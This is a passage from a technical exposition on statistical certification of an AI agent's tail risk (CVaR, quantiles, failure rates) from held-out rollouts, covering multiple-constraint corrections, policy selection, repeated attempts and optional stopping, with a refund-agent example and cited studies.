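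The table compares the methods on the 2,000 money-channel rollouts. The fixed-c rows use c = 0 for the first two columns and c = 0.5 for the last. Brown's row assumes that the tiny random amount is added to each cost.

| Method | Extra requirement | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample CVaR (no guarantee) | – | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Brown | continuous cost, limits on both sides | 0.450 | 0.712 | vacuous |
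| DKW | none | 0.404 | 0.698 | vacuous |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | limits on both sides | 0.266 | 0.569 | vacuous |
| Fixed c, empirical Bernstein | c chosen in advance | 0.211 | 0.422 | 0.715 |
| Fixed c, betting with λ = 0.5 | c and λ chosen in advance | 0.171 | 0.342 | 0.650 |

The tester also has to choose the method before the test. Computing every row and reporting the smallest number would repeat the mistake of choosing c from the held-out data.

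### Curves with a smaller allowance near the top

A tester who bounds only a single mean can't choose the tail fraction afterwards. A lower limit on the whole cumulative distribution allows that choice, and its allowance can vary with height. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) sets a separate limit for each of the sorted costs.

As with the DKW inequality, we can generate the costs from n uniform draws between 0 and 1. F at the i-th smallest cost is then at least the i-th smallest draw, which follows a known Beta distribution that is narrow when i is close to n. The Berk–Jones approach uses these distributions to set a lower limit on F at each observed cost. Each limit has the same small probability of failing on its own, and we solve numerically for the value that makes the chance of any failure δ.

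Suppose each limit may fail with probability 0.001. With 2,000 rollouts, the upper bound on the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the largest observed cost is then 0.34%, compared with 2.74% from the DKW inequality. The rest of the calculation is the same, except that the new curve replaces the lowered one, and it still needs a largest possible cost. Snell and colleagues also introduce a truncated version, which can tighten the other limits by dropping those for low costs that don't affect the CVaR.

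They tested the bounds on a neural network that lists the objects in a photograph, with a loss between 0 and 1 for missed and wrongly added objects. Each trial used 500 images to choose among 500 settings of the network's decision threshold, and 1,500 others to measure the loss. The truncated version guaranteed that the average over the worst tenth of losses was at most 0.419, and the full Berk–Jones version guaranteed at most 0.453. A curve with a uniform allowance, as in the DKW bound, guaranteed only 0.971. The measured averages were between 0.21 and 0.23.

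This comparison exaggerates the gain for a single frozen policy, because the experiment divided the error probability of 0.05 among 500 thresholds, leaving 0.0001 for each. With 500 images, that makes ε/α about 0.96, compared with 0.55 for a single policy. The experiment also gives some support for bounding one mean when only one number matters. The average loss was 0.048, and the upper bound on it was 0.055 with a betting bound and 0.088 with the Berk–Jones curve.

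*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the remaining slack. The n sorted costs divide the range of possible costs into n + 1 bins. Before any data are drawn, every way of distributing m future episodes among these bins is equally likely. The method simulates many such distributions, raises each future cost to the top of its bin, and computes the risk each time. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these risks. It applies to the risk measured on the m future episodes. As m grows, that risk approaches the true CVaR, and the bound for the money channel approaches about 0.16, close to the textbook limit of 0.153.

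The proof of this bound seems to have a gap. The bin counts are uniformly distributed on average over all batches, but the proof assumes they are uniform for the particular batch observed. If that batch contains no large costs, the top bin is wide and will contain more future episodes than usual. For a mean, in the limit of many future episodes, the method coincides with an interval that Learned-Miller and Thomas proposed in 2020 and conjectured, but could not prove, always holds. On the money channel, the betting bound is almost as tight and has a complete proof.

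The measured gains are nevertheless large. Shi and colleagues used 200 images to tune a labelling threshold so that the average over the worst fifth of losses would stay within 0.4 with 90% confidence, then measured the risk on 500 other images. Over 1,000 repetitions, their method kept the measured risk within the limit 95.9% of the time, and the measured risk differed from the limit by 0.082 on average. The truncated Berk–Jones method tuned the threshold much more cautiously, so the average difference was 0.325 and the network listed 6.8 objects per image instead of 3.3. These figures describe a tuned threshold, so they don't translate directly into the width of a certificate for a fixed policy.

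The same experiment included a method whose guarantee holds only as n approaches infinity. It kept the measured risk within the limit in 84% of repetitions, short of the required 90%. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because risk measured on 500 images varies around the true risk. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using large-sample formulas with a few hundred rollouts.

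Another family of bounds is based on how much the observed distribution would have to change to reach a given CVaR. These bounds measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the altered distribution would make the observed data very improbable. By this measure, the worst distribution that the DKW inequality allows is very far from the observed one. For a bounded cost, the smallest divergence needed to bring the mean to m equals the average growth in the logarithm of the gambler's money under the best fixed stake, so the KL and betting approaches are closely related.

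*Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) develops KL-based bounds for CVaR to find the option with the lowest tail risk from as few samples as possible. The resulting intervals stay valid when a tester checks them repeatedly, and they are typically narrower than those from estimators that truncate large costs. They rely on a known limit on a moment of the cost, such as its mean square, instead of the largest possible cost. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't supply this limit. In simulation it can sometimes be derived mathematically, and for financial returns they suggest a pragmatic estimate with a generous margin.

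### Quantiles and failure rates

If a tester can't justify any limit on the costs, the simplest quantity to certify instead is the failure rate, the probability p that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. Each rollout either fails or doesn't, so the number of failures in n rollouts follows a binomial distribution whatever the distribution of the costs.

The exact one-sided bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

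Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) = δ, with j running from 0 to k,

where k is the observed number of failures and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j rollouts from n. With no failures, this reduces to (1 − p)^n = δ. At δ = 0.05, 59 rollouts without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 5%, and 299 certify at most 1%. A clean batch of 2,000 certifies at most 0.15%.

Quantile bounds use the same counting argument in reverse. The largest of 299 costs is an upper bound on the 0.99 quantile with 95% confidence, and with more rollouts the tester can use a lower-ranked cost. In the photograph experiment, the 0.9 quantile of the loss was about 0.13. Snell and colleagues bounded it at 0.166 using a single cost from the sorted list, compared with 0.179 using the Berk–Jones curve and 0.287 using the DKW inequality.

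When costs are discrete, an upper bound on a quantile can stay loose however many samples there are. Budde and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its median is 1, but it would be 2 if the probability of a 1 were even slightly below one half. Samples can't rule that out, so a valid upper bound stays at 2. The same would happen with the refund agent at the 0.9 quantile if exactly 90% of requests cost nothing. CVaR bounds don't have this problem, because CVaR changes only slightly when a small amount of probability moves between bounded costs.

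The larger loss is that failure rates, like quantiles, don't measure severity. On the money channel, 100 of the 2,000 rollouts cost something, and the Clopper–Pearson bound on that rate is 5.9%. If the tester knows only the rate and the largest possible cost, the CVaR could be as high as 0.059/0.1 = 0.59, which is over the shop's limit.

Choosing a higher threshold recovers some of the lost information. An episode that costs more than c exceeds it by at most 1 − c, so CVaR_α(X) ≤ c + (1 − c)p/α, where p is now the probability of a cost above c. Twenty rollouts cost more than 0.2, which bounds p at about 1.5% and the CVaR at about 0.32. Using several thresholds recovers more. If the tester fixes thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in advance and divides the error probability equally among them, the binomial bounds on the probabilities of exceeding them are 6.1%, 1.6% and 0.2%. The mean cost is then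 at most 0.2 × 0.061 + 0.3 × 0.016 + 0.5 × 0.002, or about 0.018, and the CVaR is at most about 0.18. This is nearly as tight as the betting bound, but it depends on thresholds that match the costs the agent incurs, and it again requires a largest possible cost.

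## What does it cost to certify several constraints at once?

The DKW bound on the refund agent's money channel is 0.404, within the limit of 0.45, but the shop has three other channels to certify. The number of extra rollouts this requires depends on what the tester wants to claim. The tester needs 46% more rollouts to state a bound of the same width for each of the four channels, with 95% confidence that all four hold together. If the tester only wants to decide whether the agent meets all four limits, keeping the probability of false acceptance at 5% requires no extra rollouts.

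### Bounds that hold together

If the tester computes each of the four channels' bounds at an error probability of 0.05, at least one bound can fail in more than 5% of batches, because the bounds can fail in different batches. The share could be 1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5% if the failures are independent, or 20% if they never coincide.

The standard remedy is to compute each of the m bounds at an error probability of δ/m. Let A_j be the event that the bound for channel j is below that channel's true CVaR. Whenever any bound fails, the number of failed bounds is at least one, so the probability of a failure is at most the expected number of failures:

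Pr[A_1 or A_2 or … or A_m] ≤ Pr[A_1] + Pr[A_2] + … + Pr[A_m] ≤ m × δ/m = δ.

All m bounds therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This union-bound proof makes no assumption about how the channels depend on one another, because expected values add up whether or not the events are related. In the refund example the channels are almost certainly dependent, since a customer who tricks the agent into paying may also trick it into disclosing data. The tester can still score all four channels on the same 2,000 rollouts, as long as the rollouts are independent of one another.

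For the DKW bound, the allowance ε depends on ln(1/δ)/n. Replacing δ with δ/m means n must grow by a factor of ln(m/δ)/ln(1/δ) to keep ε the same. The table shows this factor at δ = 0.05, and the money channel's bounds if the tester keeps to 2,000 rollouts.

| Channels m | Growth in rollouts for equal DKW width | DKW bound, n = 2,000 | Betting bound, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.404 | 0.171 |
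| 4 | 1.46 | 0.461 | 0.185 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.517 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 2.54 | 0.566 | 0.217 |

The number of rollouts needed grows only logarithmically with the number of channels. A hundred channels need about two and a half times as many rollouts as one, a far smaller increase than making the tail fraction ten times smaller would require. Still, correcting for four channels changes the result here. The money channel's DKW bound rises to 0.461, above the limit, and the tester would need about 2,140 rollouts to bring it back to 0.45. The choice of method matters much more than the number of channels. A betting bound corrected for 100 channels is still only about half the DKW bound for one.

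*Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (Santra, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to 602 constraints. It checks a fixed operating plan for a crystallization process against two quality limits at each of 301 points in time. Each constraint allows a violation probability of 10%, so it is a limit on the 0.9 quantile. Bounding that quantile with a two-sided DKW band at δ = 0.05 requires ε to be at most 0.1, which takes 185 samples for one constraint and 505 for all 602. The paper uses 200 samples in its illustration, so it describes the resulting curves as risk indicators and not as formal certificates.

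The gate in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* also uses a union bound. For each constraint, it estimates the probability that a trajectory exceeds that constraint's cost budget, adds ρ/2, and compares the sum with the allowed probability. The tester chooses the margin ρ. With 2 ln(2m/δ)/ρ² trajectories, all m estimates are within ρ/2 of the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

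The experiment with this gate had one constraint, a margin of 0.0035 and δ = 0.05, which required 602,267 trajectories. The estimated violation probability was 0.1262, so the upper bound was 0.1279. This was below the limit of 0.13, so the policy passed. The policy's true violation probability was 0.1260. With four constraints, the formula gives about 828,600 trajectories. The paper counts a separate batch of that size for each constraint, or about 3.3 million trajectories in total, but its proof also holds for one shared batch.

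### Deciding whether every constraint holds

If the shop only wants to know whether the agent meets all its limits, each channel's bound can use the full error probability of 0.05.

To see why, suppose the agent is infeasible. At least one channel, say delay, then has a true CVaR above 0.45. The gate accepts the agent only if every bound is at most 0.45, including the bound for delay. But a bound of 0.45 or less on delay is below delay's true CVaR, so it has failed. The other three bounds can block acceptance but can't cause it, so

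Pr[gate accepts] ≤ Pr[bound for delay ≤ 0.45] ≤ δ.

The agent and the distribution of episodes determine which channel is over its limit. The tester doesn't use the data to choose that channel, so there is no selection to correct for.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The hypothesis that the agent is infeasible is a union, because failing on any one channel makes it true, and the gate accepts only in the intersection of the channels' passing regions. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed the test for buyers who inspect a product before accepting it, and a journal article with the same title followed in 1982. Berger thought the test was too simple to be new, but knew of only special cases.

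Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which must meet nine standards for properties such as tear strength, colourfastness and flammability. Some of the measurements are continuous, others are counts, and some are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model of all nine would be very difficult to build. The test doesn't require one because each property is tested separately. Similarly, the shop could use a CVaR bound for money and a Clopper–Pearson bound for the rate of privacy failures.

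The rules for drug trials follow the same logic. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calls outcomes co-primary endpoints when a drug must improve all of them to count as effective. For example, a migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The trial tests each endpoint at the full significance level because it succeeds only if every endpoint passes.

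The tester cannot allow an error probability above 5% on any channel, because an agent may be over its limit on that channel alone. With an error probability of 0.47 per channel, an agent over its limit on all four channels would pass less than 5% of the time if the four bounds failed independently. But an agent over its limit on only one channel could pass with a probability of up to 47%. Berger shows that, in general, false acceptance is most likely when one property narrowly fails its standard and all the others are very good, because the decision then depends on a single test. The FDA rejects even a modest increase in the significance level of each co-primary endpoint, from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07.

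The refund agent therefore passes the gate with its money bound of 0.404, provided the other three channels also pass at δ = 0.05. It would have failed under the union bound.

The largest of the four uncorrected bounds is also a valid 95% upper bound on the largest of the four true CVaRs, because only the bound for the truly worst channel has to hold. If the largest bound is 0.404, the shop can state with 95% confidence that no channel's CVaR exceeds 0.404. When the limits differ between channels, the smallest margin between a bound and its limit is likewise a valid 95% lower bound on the smallest true margin. The shop can't also quote a separate, smaller upper bound for privacy and claim 95% confidence that both it and the 0.404 hold.

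Santra and colleagues therefore correct for more than their decision requires, because they accept a plan only if the largest of the 602 quantile bounds is within the limit. Without the union bound, a one-sided DKW band needs only 150 samples for this decision, however many constraints there are. Their 200 samples would have been enough for the sampling error, but a formal certificate would also need a guaranteed limit on the error of the fast approximate model they sampled from.

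Lehmann proved in 1952, in a theorem Berger draws on, that under certain conditions no monotone test can accept more good policies than this one with the same protection against bad ones. A test is monotone if better results on every channel never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, construct a more powerful test for normally distributed data with known covariances. Where Lehmann's conditions hold, any more powerful test must be non-monotone, which would be hard to defend in a safety gate. Rollout costs are also rarely close to normally distributed.

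### Claims about individual channels

The shop needs the correction again when it makes claims about individual channels, either by reporting every channel's margin or by announcing which channels passed when an agent fails the gate. An agent that is over its limit on all four channels has at most a 5% chance of passing the gate, but the chance that at least one of its channels passes can be as high as 20%.

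The FDA makes the same distinction. If a burn treatment counts as successful when it either speeds up wound closure or reduces scarring, the trial has two chances of success and needs a correction. With ten independent endpoints, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is about 22%.

The simplest refinement of the union bound is to divide δ unequally. The proof only requires the shares to add up to δ, so a tester who expects money to be the tightest channel can give it a larger share. FDA mentions weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four endpoints. If money gets the largest weight, its error probability is 0.02 and its DKW bound is 0.443, which is within the limit. The channel with the smallest weight gets 0.005, and if it had no costs in any rollout, its bound would be 0.364, compared with 0.331 under equal shares. The tester has to choose the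 shares before the test, as with c in the fixed-c bounds.

Šidák's correction makes the shares slightly larger. If the bounds fail independently, each with probability s, then all m hold with probability (1 − s)^m. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives s = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). For four channels, s is 0.01274 instead of 0.0125, and the money channel's bound falls from 0.461 to 0.460. The FDA, which describes a version with unequal shares, says the method is valid for independent or positively correlated endpoints but can exceed the intended error rate for negatively correlated ones.

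That condition is doubtful for the refund agent. An agent that takes longer to check a request may be less likely to pay out wrongly, which would make delay and money negatively related. Four shares of 0.01274 add up to only 0.051, so the extra assumption would lower the bound by just 0.001, which hardly justifies making it.

A tester could also estimate the dependence from the data. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) choose rules for sending text messages to customers. With high probability, the chosen rule must not worsen any of several guardrail outcomes, such as messaging costs, by more than a set tolerance. Their finite-sample method combines an empirical Bernstein bound with a union bound over the guardrails and candidate rules. Such bounds can be conservative, so the paper also offers a large-sample version that adjusts the correction for covariance.

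Strongly correlated estimates tend to be wrong together, so a correction that accounts for the correlation can be smaller than the union bound. With four channels the gain is small, because the textbook 95% limit for the money channel is 0.153 with no correction and 0.161 with the union bound, and the adjusted limit would fall between them. The adjusted limit would also lose the finite-sample guarantee.

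#### Clearing channels one at a time

Some procedures improve on the union bound when the tester wants a pass or fail for each channel rather than a number. They use each channel's p-value, here the smallest error probability at which the channel's bound would meet its limit. For the money channel, ε must be at most 0.032, so the p-value is exp(−2 × 2,000 × 0.032²) = 0.0166. A channel with no costs in any rollout has a p-value of 0.0003.

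Suppose no refund rollout disclosed private data or included an unauthorised action, but the agent failed the gate because delay missed its limit even at δ = 0.05. The shop wants to tell its engineers which channels are within their limits. Under the union bound, a channel passes if its p-value is at most 0.0125, so privacy and unauthorised actions pass but money does not.

Holm's procedure tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each success. With four channels, the thresholds are δ/4, δ/3, δ/2 and δ, and the procedure stops at the first failure. Privacy and unauthorised actions pass easily. Money also passes, at a threshold of δ/2 = 0.025, but delay fails at δ.

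The relaxed thresholds still keep the chance of wrongly clearing any channel to at most δ. Suppose k of the m channels are truly over their limits. Before the procedure wrongly clears the first of these, it can have passed at most m − k channels, so the threshold for that first one is at most δ/k. The chance that any of the k bad channels has a p-value of δ/k or less is at most k × δ/k = δ. Like the union bound, Holm's procedure works under any dependence between channels.

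Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing. To clear money, the tester takes each of the eight sets of channels that include money and tests, at level δ, the hypothesis that every channel in the set is over its limit. The tester clears money only after rejecting all eight hypotheses. Clearing any channel that is truly over its limit would require rejecting the true hypothesis about the set of all such channels, which happens with probability at most δ. Using the union bound to test each set gives Holm's procedure. A sharper test could clear more channels, but it would usually need an assumption about dependence.

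Another option, which the FDA calls the fixed-sequence method, is to fix the order of the channels in advance and test each at the full δ until one fails. A false claim can occur only if the first bad channel in the order passes, which has probability at most δ. With the order privacy, unauthorised actions, money, delay, the shop would have cleared the first three channels, but with delay first it would have cleared none. The method suits a gate because an agent that passes every test has passed the gate at the full δ, and one that fails may still have some channels cleared.

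The shop can't get the same benefit by running the gate at full δ and switching to Holm's procedure if the agent fails. For two channels, this is the Hochberg procedure, which starts from the largest p-value. The FDA notes that Hochberg's procedure can fail to control the error rate for some negatively correlated tests. With two channels and δ = 0.05, the chance of a false claim can reach 7.5%.

Once an agent has passed the gate, a team may want to report something else about it, such as a bound on its average running cost. Vincent and colleagues compute this bound from new rollouts. Reusing the old rollouts and splitting δ between the two tasks also limits the overall probability of accepting a bad agent or understating the running cost. But among the batches that pass the gate, the running-cost bound could fail more often than its share of δ, because those batches may tend to be ones in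 which the running cost happened to be low. New rollouts avoid this problem.

### Bounding the largest cost in each rollout

The tester can take the largest of the four costs in each rollout and bound the CVaR of that, instead of bounding each channel separately. No channel's cost is above the largest cost, so no channel's CVaR is above this one. A single bound at full δ therefore covers all four channels. If the limits differ, the tester can divide each cost by its limit before taking the largest, then compare the bound with 1.

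The DKW bound depends on whether the same rollouts are bad on several channels. Suppose the costs on all four channels have the same distribution as those on the money channel. If each rollout has the same cost on every channel, its largest cost equals that cost, and the DKW bound is 0.404. If no rollout is bad on more than one channel, the largest cost is 0.5 in 80 rollouts and 0.2 in another 320. The worst 200 rollouts then average 0.32, and the bound is 0.539. If the channels are independent, the bound is about 0.537. The union bound is 0.461 in all three cases.

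This method has no advantage over the gate for showing that four separate limits hold. Its DKW bound can't be lower than the largest of the four uncorrected DKW bounds, which is 0.404 however the bad rollouts overlap. That uncorrected bound already supports the claim that no channel's CVaR is above 0.404.

The method is useful for a different claim, about the largest harm in each episode. When the channels' bad rollouts don't overlap, each channel has a sample CVaR of 0.13, but the largest harm averages 0.32 over the worst tenth of episodes. A shop that wants few customers to suffer serious harm of any kind should probably limit the second number. Santra and colleagues similarly point out that even if each of their 602 constraints has at most a 10% chance of being violated, every run could still violate at least one.

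Drug trials also combine outcomes, for example by counting the first heart attack, stroke or death as a single event. FDA warns that such a composite can improve mainly because of its least important component, while a more important one gets worse. In a kidney trial that FDA cites, 52% of first events were a doubling of a blood marker and 29% were deaths. A trial compares the composite with a control group, so an improvement in one component can offset a worsening in another. The largest-cost bound is safer in this respect because it is also an upper bound on every channel's cost.

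### Why good policies fail more often

Adding channels to the gate makes a feasible policy more likely to fail, but doesn't raise the probability of accepting an infeasible one. Suppose a feasible policy has a 90% chance of passing each of four channels. Its chance of passing all four is 66% if the failures are independent, and can be anywhere from 60% to 90% depending on how they overlap. FDA gives the example of a trial that has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, and so a 64% chance of success on both. It recommends larger trials to compensate, and careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints.

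Suppose the refund agent's true distribution on the money channel matches the observed proportions, so its true CVaR is 0.13. With 1,500 rollouts, the channel's DKW bound at full δ meets the limit about 60% of the time. If the other three channels are independent and have the same distribution, the agent passes the gate only about 13% of the time, although its true risk is less than a third of the limit on every channel. With 2,000 rollouts, it passes more than 99% of the time. If the tester divided δ by four with that many rollouts, the money channel alone would pass only about 22% of the time.

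The number of constraints also matters if the tester wants a guarantee that good policies pass. When its estimates are accurate enough to prevent false acceptance, the gate in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* also accepts any candidate whose violation probabilities are all at least ρ below their limits. To accept a bad policy, the gate must underestimate the violation probability for one particular constraint by more than ρ/2, which has probability at most exp(−nρ²/2) for any m. An overestimate of that size on any of the m constraints can make it reject a good policy, so the bound on false rejection is m times as large. At the experiment's margin of 0.0035, keeping false acceptances below 5% takes about 489,100 trajectories for any number of constraints. Ensuring that a policy with that margin on four constraints passes 95% of the time takes about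 715,400.

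## Why must the rollouts be independent of the policy and of one another?

Every bound so far assumes two kinds of independence. The held-out rollouts must play no part in producing or choosing the policy, because otherwise their costs can't be treated as random draws from the policy's cost distribution. The rollouts must also be independent of one another, because 2,000 correlated rollouts may provide no more information about the policy's risk than 100 independent ones.

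### Where the proof uses a fixed policy

Let D stand for everything that influenced the policy, including the training data, the tuning runs and the engineers' judgement. Once D is fixed, so are the policy and its cost distribution F. If the held-out rollouts are independent of D, their costs are n independent draws from F even after we condition on D. The DKW inequality then applies to this particular F, and

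Pr[ CVaR_α(X) > U | D ] ≤ δ.

This is true for every possible D, so averaging over D gives the same limit for the whole process of training and testing. It doesn't matter how D led to the policy, so even a policy that badly overfits its training data gets a valid bound, though probably a high one.

If the rollouts are part of D, conditioning on D fixes their costs, so the inequality has no random draws to apply to. Suppose the refund agent has a true CVaR of 0.5, which is over the limit. Engineers find every request in the held-out batch with a nonzero cost and add the correct answers to the agent's instructions. When they rerun the agent on the same 2,000 requests, every cost is zero and the DKW bound is 0.274, but its CVaR on new requests is still 0.5 because it handles them as before.

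### Keeping the best of several policies

Even if held-out rollouts are used only to choose among finished policies, the guarantee breaks. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies. The tester runs a fresh batch of rollouts for each policy, computes a bound from each batch and keeps the policy with the lowest bound. That bound comes from the luckiest batch. Because all the policies have the same true risk, the lowest bound is valid only if all 100 are. If each bound fails with probability 5%, all 100 are valid with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the chosen bound fails with probability 99.4%.

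At the other extreme, the policies' costs could lie in ranges that don't overlap. The tester then picks the same policy whatever the batches contain, and that policy's bound fails only 5% of the time. The tester doesn't know which case applies, so the correction has to cover the worst case.

For K policies, Vincent and colleagues set each bound's error probability by Šidák's correction, with K in place of m. The union bound's δ/K is simpler, and with K = 100 it gives 0.0005, almost the same as Šidák's 0.000513. Šidák's correction also requires separate rollouts for each policy, whereas δ/K remains valid if the tester runs every policy on the same 2,000 requests. Sharing requests makes the comparison between policies fairer, so δ/K is usually the better choice.

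Vincent and colleagues tested their correction on a simulated robot hand, the Shadow Hand, turning an egg of uncertain density and friction to a set position. They prepared 20 sequences of motor commands and ran each 30 times. For each sequence, they computed an upper bound on the 0.7 quantile of the cost, with an allowed error probability of δ = 0.2, then kept the sequence with the lowest bound. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound fell below the true quantile more than 20% of the time, while the corrected bound met its target. By their formula, the uncorrected bound is the 24th smallest of the 30 costs and the corrected bound is the 27th smallest.

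Selection matters more when the bound is tighter. The quantile bound in this experiment fails about 16% of the time for a single sequence with continuous costs, close to the 20% allowed. The DKW bound on CVaR at α = 0.1 is much looser. With 2,000 rollouts, its allowance is at least four standard deviations everywhere in the top tenth of the distribution, so it fails less than once in 10,000 batches whatever the cost distribution. Even the lowest of 100 such bounds would fail less than 1% of the time. A tester who switches to a tighter method loses this accidental protection and needs the correction more.

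With K policies and m channels, each bound gets δ/(Km) if the tester wants all K × m bounds to hold together. If the tester only wants to avoid accepting an infeasible policy, each bound gets δ/K, because the gate needs no correction for channels, only a union bound over the K policies. The table gives the money channel's DKW bound for one policy and for ten, with four channels each, and the number of rollouts per policy that would bring it down to 0.45.

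| Claim | Error probability per bound | Bound, n = 2,000 | Rollouts for 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, decision only | 0.05 | 0.404 | 1,460 |
| Ten policies, decision only | 0.005 | 0.494 | 2,590 |
| Ten policies, all 40 bounds | 0.00125 | 0.539 | 3,260 |

### Choosing on one batch and certifying on another

The tester can avoid the correction by splitting the rollouts into two batches, using the first to choose a policy and the second only to certify it. The first batch is then part of D, so the conditioning argument applies to the second at the full δ.

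Splitting the rollouts between selection and certification can greatly reduce the number needed. Certifying ten refund agents at δ/10 takes 25,900 rollouts if each agent gets its own 2,590. Running each agent 200 times and certifying only the best on 2,000 new requests takes 4,000. But the choice of agent is less reliable. With 200 rollouts, the sample CVaR on the money channel has a standard error of about 0.044, so the tester can tell 0.13 from 0.3 but not from 0.16. The tester also has no second candidate to fall back on if the chosen agent fails certification.

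*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses a split that keeps several candidates under consideration. Its 24 candidates combine six language models with two system prompts and two settings for the randomness of the output. Three other language models judge each answer on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The aim is to certify a floor for each candidate, a score that at least 90% of its answers reach.

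The method proposes a floor for each candidate at the 7.5th percentile of its scores on a first batch of 4,000 prompts. These proposals need no statistical guarantee of their own. The method then counts how many of each candidate's answers to 2,500 new prompts score below its floor. If a floor is too high, at least 10% of all answers fall below it, so a count well under 250 is evidence that the floor is valid. The method converts each count into a p-value with an exact binomial test, uses Holm's procedure to determine which floors to certify, and selects the candidate with the highest certified floor. Because Holm's procedure allows any dependence between candidates, all 24 can answer the same prompts.

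In one of their examples, the candidate with the tenth smallest p-value, 0.0029, fails the plain union bound's threshold of δ/24 = 0.0021 but passes Holm's threshold at that step, δ/15 = 0.0033. This candidate has the highest certified floor, so the choice of procedure changes the winner. Over 500 trials, Holm's procedure certified 10.8 candidates on average, compared with 7.4 for the union bound, and the average winning floor rose from 60.9 to 62.4. The winner's floor was valid in 96.4% of trials, against a target of 95%.

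A tester who named a single candidate after the first batch could test its floor at the full 0.05 level. Testing all 24 makes each test somewhat weaker, but it gives the tester other candidates to deploy if the first choice fails. Shihab and colleagues' method still certified nothing acceptable in 2.4% of trials. That share rose to 12.6% when the proposed floor was the bottom 9% instead of 7.5%, because a higher floor leaves less margin for the test.

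### Trying again after a failure

Suppose an agent fails the gate, the engineers revise it, and the tester runs the new version on fresh rollouts at δ = 0.05. Each test is valid by itself, since everything that happened earlier belongs to D. But if the tester runs ten versions this way and all are infeasible, the chance that at least one passes can be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

To limit this chance to δ, the tester has to divide δ among the attempts. If the number of attempts has a known maximum, equal shares are simplest. Otherwise the shares need to form an infinite series that adds up to no more than δ. Halving the share each time gives δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on. Shares of 6δ/(π²i²) for attempt i also add up to δ, but shrink more slowly in the long run. The table shows how many rollouts the money channel would need to pass each attempt, with costs in the usual proportions.

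| Attempt | Ten equal shares | Halving | Shares proportional to 1/i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,590 | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| 2 | 2,590 | 2,140 | 2,380 |
| 3 | 2,590 | 2,480 | 2,780 |
| 10 | 2,590 | 4,850 | 3,950 |

Even the tenth attempt needs only about three times as many rollouts as a single test at full δ. Each attempt normally needs a new batch, and this adds more rollouts than the increase in batch size does.

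The tester can reuse a batch by revealing very little about it. Suppose the engineers learn only that the gate rejected their agent, and the process ends at the first pass. Before the third attempt, all they know about the batch is that it produced two rejections. Given everything else they know, this determines what they build next, so the candidates form a fixed list, and the union bound covers that list even if every candidate is tested on the same rollouts. More detailed feedback uses up the allowance quickly. If the tester reveals which of the four channels failed, a rejection can take 15 forms and could lead to 15 different second candidates, so the second attempt's share of the allowance has to be divided by 15.

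A language model that writes its own candidates usually gets far more feedback than this. In *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes rules for ordering stock. The system replays each rule on past demand and compares its cost with those of a baseline rule and the best rule so far. The model sees the results before writing the next rule. The method divides δ equally among the largest number of comparisons that can occur. With five baseline rules, the rule currently in use and ten rounds of search, that number is 25, so each comparison gets 0.002 at δ = 0.05.

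Huang and colleagues' proof applies the conditioning argument once per comparison, so each comparison needs replay data that are fresh given everything the model had seen when it wrote the rule. They acknowledge that reusing the same demand histories to guide the search and to evaluate later rules doesn't automatically meet this condition, and they suggest using independent simulations or blocks of history set aside in advance. A real shop has only one demand history, so in practice this condition probably limits the number of rounds more than the division of δ does.

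Another approach limits the expected number of mistakes instead of the chance of making any. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) plan when to replace a deployed policy with a retrained one. One of their motivations is FDA guidance that lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices specify in advance how they will develop and evaluate changes. An update counts as unsafe if the new policy has a lower average value than the one it replaces. More frequent updates deliver improvements sooner but create more chances for an unsafe one, so the plan keeps the expected number of unsafe updates within a set limit.

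The expected number of false acceptances is the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the mistakes are related. Ten gate decisions at δ = 0.05 therefore produce at most 0.5 false acceptances in expectation, and a hundred produce at most five. An organisation that can reverse a bad update may find this more useful than a limit on the chance of ever making one, which would require a much smaller δ for each decision. Zhou and colleagues estimate the risks from past training runs, and note that a schedule can meet the estimated budget while exceeding the true one. Their method is therefore a planning tool, and each update would still need a held-out test.

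### Stopping when the bound looks good

Repeated testing also occurs within a single batch. A tester might recompute the DKW bound after every hundred rollouts and stop as soon as it falls below 0.45. Budde and colleagues explain that this is unsound because the DKW inequality assumes that the tester sets n in advance. Here n depends on the costs, and the tester tends to stop just after a run of unusually low costs. Each extra check adds another chance of error. If the tester never stopped, some bound would almost certainly be too low, because the error of an average eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors.

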